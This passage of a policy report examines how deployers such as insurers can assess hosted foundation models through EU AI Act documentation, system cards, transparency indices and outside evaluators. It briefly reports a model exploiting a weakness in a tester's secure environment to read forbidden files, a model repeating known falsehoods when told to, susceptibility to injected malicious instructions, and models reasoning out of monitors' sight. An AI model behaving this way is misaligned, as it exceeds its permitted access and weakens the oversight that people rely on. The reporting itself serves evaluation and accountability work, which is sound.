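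The regulators asked these sensible questions after a year of serious security incidents. But a bank could answer all of them well without checking whether its hosted model reads loan files correctly. Anand and colleagues relied on unnamed sources, and examiners may also be asking about accuracy. If so, a bank with no test results can currently reply that the federal guidance on validating models does not apply to its model.

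## Vendor disclosure and outside testing of foundation models

A company that cannot inspect a hosted model can still read what the vendor writes about it and what outsiders with better access have found. In the European Union, vendors must by law supply some of this information.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the law as of 27 July 2026, requires vendors to give documentation to companies that build these models into AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, though vendors may protect their trade secrets. Vendors must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

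Some customers have no right to the documentation. An insurer that builds its own claims-sorting software around a hosted model probably has that right, because the Act treats a company that puts a system into service under its own name as the system's "provider". If the insurer buys a finished claims tool instead, the tool's maker receives the documentation and the insurer has to ask the maker for it. The Act uses "deployer" only for the user of an AI system, so an insurer that builds and uses its own tool is both a provider and a deployer.

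The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the documentation to cover, at a minimum, the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters (the weights), licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. It does not require test results. The vendor must record its evaluation results for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request them.

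Vendors can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop, as Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's *Model Documentation Form* divides the information between the companies that build on a model and the authorities:

| Companies that build on the model receive | Only authorities can request |
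|---|---|
| Model name, versions and release date | Evidence that the model is authentic |
| Architecture in about 20 words, and a size range such as 100 to 500 billion parameters | The exact number of parameters |
| Intended or prohibited uses, in about 200 words | The training process and the reasons for the main design choices |
| Types of data source, such as web pages or user data | The subjects, regions and languages of the data |
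| How the vendor cleaned and filtered the data | How the vendor looked for bias in the data |

Some of this is useful for sorting claims. For example, the maximum input size shows whether a long claim file will fit. But an insurer that receives letters in Polish would also like to know how much Polish was in the training data, and to have proof that the vendor has not swapped the model. The form reserves both for authorities. Even authorities may not learn much from the proof, because the form's suggested evidence for a hosted model is the web address of the service, which can stay the same when the weights change.

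The form has no field for error rates, so a vendor can complete it without revealing how often the model is wrong. A buyer could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations requires that information. The argument seems sound, but the vendor can reply that it has followed the Code.

Vendors that publish a model's weights under an open licence do not have to supply the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as posing a systemic risk. Their customers may therefore get less documentation, but they can run as many tests on the weights as they like.

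Vendors' documentation duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Hill reported that the AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. In July 2026, the EU postponed part of the Act. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, explains that the postponement covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, so the documentation duties are unaffected.

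### What EU law requires of deployers

That chapter contains most of the duties of companies that use AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions and appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative. If the system appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

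Article 26 does not require deployers to test the system on their own cases before relying on it. A hospital or bank could follow the instructions, appoint a trained supervisor and keep every log without measuring how often the system is wrong. Banks and insurers have a lighter duty, because they can meet the monitoring requirement by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

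These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act's high-risk insurance uses do not include sorting home and motor claims, so the insurer in the earlier example would probably have no duties under Article 26 even then.

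Article 4 does apply to every company that uses AI. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since July 2026 they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A short training course might be enough, even if the staff who use a model to sort claims still don't know its most common error.

### What a system card can tell an insurer

A system card is a vendor's public report on how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is about 210 pages long. The two models have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards and is available to all customers, so an insurer would normally rent Fable.

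The card gives partial answers to some of the insurer's questions:

| Question | Answer in the system card | What the insurer has to test itself |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model work in all the languages we receive? | Quality varies by language; Anthropic ran two multilingual tests | The error rate on its own letters in each language |
| Can a hidden instruction in an attachment fool it? | On one outside benchmark, it resists such attacks better than any earlier Claude model | Whether an attachment can move a claim to another queue |
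| Does it make things up? | It invents inputs less often than previous models | How often it misreports an injury or a date |
| Does it admit when it doesn't know? | On factual questions without sources, it declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 | Whether it flags a claim that is too unclear to sort |
| How many urgent claims will it miss? | None | The miss rate on about 300 urgent claims |

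Even partial answers can save work. If an insurer learns that quality varies by language, it knows where to look for errors first. Anthropic also reports that the model is more willing than recent Claude models to repeat something it knows to be false when instructed to, if the harm seems low. An insurer that uses the model to write to claimants should therefore check its own prompt for false statements, such as a claim that a person has read every letter.

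Some test results are for a slightly different product from the one the insurer would use. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos, without Fable's extra safeguards. It also found that the instructions used on its own website improved how the model handled harmful requests. The insurer writes its own instructions, so it may get different results.

Tests of ordinary capabilities take up about 40 pages of the card, and tests of professional work only about five. The professional tests include office documents and legal tasks, but not insurance claims. Most of the other pages cover whether the model could help build weapons or attack computers, whether it deceives its users, and the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but the card includes unfavorable findings, such as the model exploiting a weakness in an outside tester's secure environment to read files it was not supposed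 to reach.

Even if a vendor published its model's accuracy on insurance claims, an insurer would still have to measure how often the model misses urgent claims, using the insurer's own definition of urgent.

OpenAI makes a similar point about its own tests in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about whether the model behaves as intended, but the same is true of accuracy. OpenAI added it six days after publishing the card, so a deployer that saves a copy should check for later changes.

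System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced the next version of both models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. The insurer's first validation would take one person longer than that, about four months.

### How much vendors disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores vendors on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. Vendors averaged 37 out of 100 in the October 2023 edition and 58 in a follow-up six months later, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The average fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave IBM 95 points and xAI and Midjourney 14 each in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

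The fall is partly the result of a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, explains that researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. The set of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Any of those six may have lost points for information that exists but is hard to find.

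The index measures openness, not quality. A vendor can earn a point by publishing a bad test result, and one indicator in the earlier editions was whether a company disclosed the wages it pays for labelling data. An insurer could use the scores to guess which vendors will answer its questions, but a higher score is no reason to expect IBM's model to sort claims better than xAI's. The models in the 2025 edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, are several generations old.

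The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) measured how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models and found uneven progress. The nonprofit was concerned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on confidential disclosure. The EU's form, for example, reserves many of the more revealing items for authorities. Confidential disclosure can still protect a deployer if an authority acts on what it learns, but it doesn't help the deployer choose a model.

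### Outside testers in 2026

A few outside organisations have tested new models before release or examined the companies that make them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had API access for ten business days and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

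METR did the work under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not assess whether the model was aligned (behaving as its developers intend) or whether Anthropic had followed its own safety policy.

METR has since gained much more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

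Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published when the model was released, stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and that outside testing was consistent with this. In November, METR, which had now seen internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. The two statements concern different measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which it could hardly have established from ten days of API access.

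Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic thought this evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it shows that "narrow" redactions can remove the most important parts of a report.

OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying how models work. The organisations each work within an agreed scope and publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

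Some governments test models themselves. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This matters to deployers that rely on a model's written reasoning to catch its mistakes. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a comparison closer to what buyers need. It found that agents built on the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. An American agency has some interest in making Chinese models look worse, but other researchers can check the result by testing DeepSeek's downloadable weights.

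Most of this work is about severe risks and whether vendors tell the truth. Testers with inside access can investigate both much better than customers can. If METR finds that a vendor's risk report understates a problem, customers have reason to read the vendor's other statements more carefully. But none of these testers has the insurer's claims or its definition of "urgent", so the insurer can't conclude from a favourable METR report that a model reads surveyors' reports correctly.

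### The case for testing by each deployer

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that hospitals should test AI models locally and repeatedly, because patients, equipment and ways of working differ between hospitals and change over time. A model that works in one hospital may therefore fail in another, or in the same hospital a year later. The revised Epic sepsis model supports their view, since hospitals needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

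The usual objections to having each organisation test the models it uses are that many lack the skill and that they would all repeat the same work. American hospitals with more money and staff were indeed more likely to test their models. But the duplication is easy to overestimate. If 200 insurers each spent 657 hours on the claims validation in the earlier example, the total would be 131,400 hours. A common examiner could write the test software, try different wordings and compare the model with a second one. Those tasks take each insurer 140 hours, so sharing them would save at most about a fifth of the total. Insurers would spend most of the remaining time finding, labelling and checking their own claims, and could share that work only if their claims and queues were similar.

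### The case for making vendors responsible

A vendor knows more about its model than its customers do and can correct a flaw for all of them at once. It has a stronger reason to do so if it pays for the harm a flaw causes. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to hold AI developers strictly liable for certain harms, which means victims would not have to prove carelessness. One advantage is that regulators don't have to know in advance which tests a developer should run.

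Weil's argument mainly concerns catastrophic harm to outsiders and is weaker for ordinary business errors. A vendor doesn't know that an insurer has told the model to treat a broken boiler as routine, and can't prevent the resulting mistakes. If the vendor had to pay for them, it might raise its prices or forbid customers to use the model for claims. It would also be hard to show whether a wrong decision came from the model, the insurer's prompt or a claims handler who ignored a warning.

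The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to new products from 9 December 2026, places some liability on AI vendors by treating software, including AI, as a product. It lets people seek compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a company's financial losses, so an insurer whose rented model approved bad claims would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

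A disclosure rule is a milder way to make vendors responsible. It lets customers compare models and outside researchers look for faults that customers would miss. Vendors object that competitors would read the documents too. Florida's hurricane reviewers deal with this by examining trade secrets in private, but then customers have to trust the reviewers. Disclosure also helps only if customers act on what they read, and many hospitals that could see Epic's formula did not.

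### The case for a common examiner

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2023), by Shah, Halamka and colleagues, proposed that several laboratories test medical AI for the whole United States. Developers and hospitals could then share expertise, data and methods that few hospitals have on their own. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina also co-wrote the argument for local validation, published about two months earlier. The two proposals are compatible, because laboratories could reject poor models before hospitals spend time on them, and each hospital could then test the rest on its own patients.

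Outside examiners would struggle to review foundation models quickly enough. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between 1 September and 9 November 2026. Florida's review of a hurricane model takes at least half a year. An examiner working at that pace would mostly approve models the vendor had already replaced. To keep up, it would have to automate many of its tests and perhaps review the vendor's testing methods instead of every new version.

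The examiner's independence would also depend on who chooses and pays it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

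AI evaluators face a different version of this conflict. METR took no payment for testing Opus 5.5, but it still depended on Anthropic for access to the unreleased model. Specialists also move between evaluators and AI companies. Kevin Klyman, who helped lead the Transparency Index, started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and said that the scores were final before then and that a colleague had independently reviewed Klyman's work.

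An approval can also make customers careless. An insurer might read "approved" as "suitable for our claims", even if the examiner tested only general accuracy and resistance to attack. If 200 insurers therefore cut back their own testing, a fault the examiner missed would reach all of them. The examiner could reduce this risk by publishing what it tested, how many errors it found and which uses it did not consider, instead of a single pass mark.
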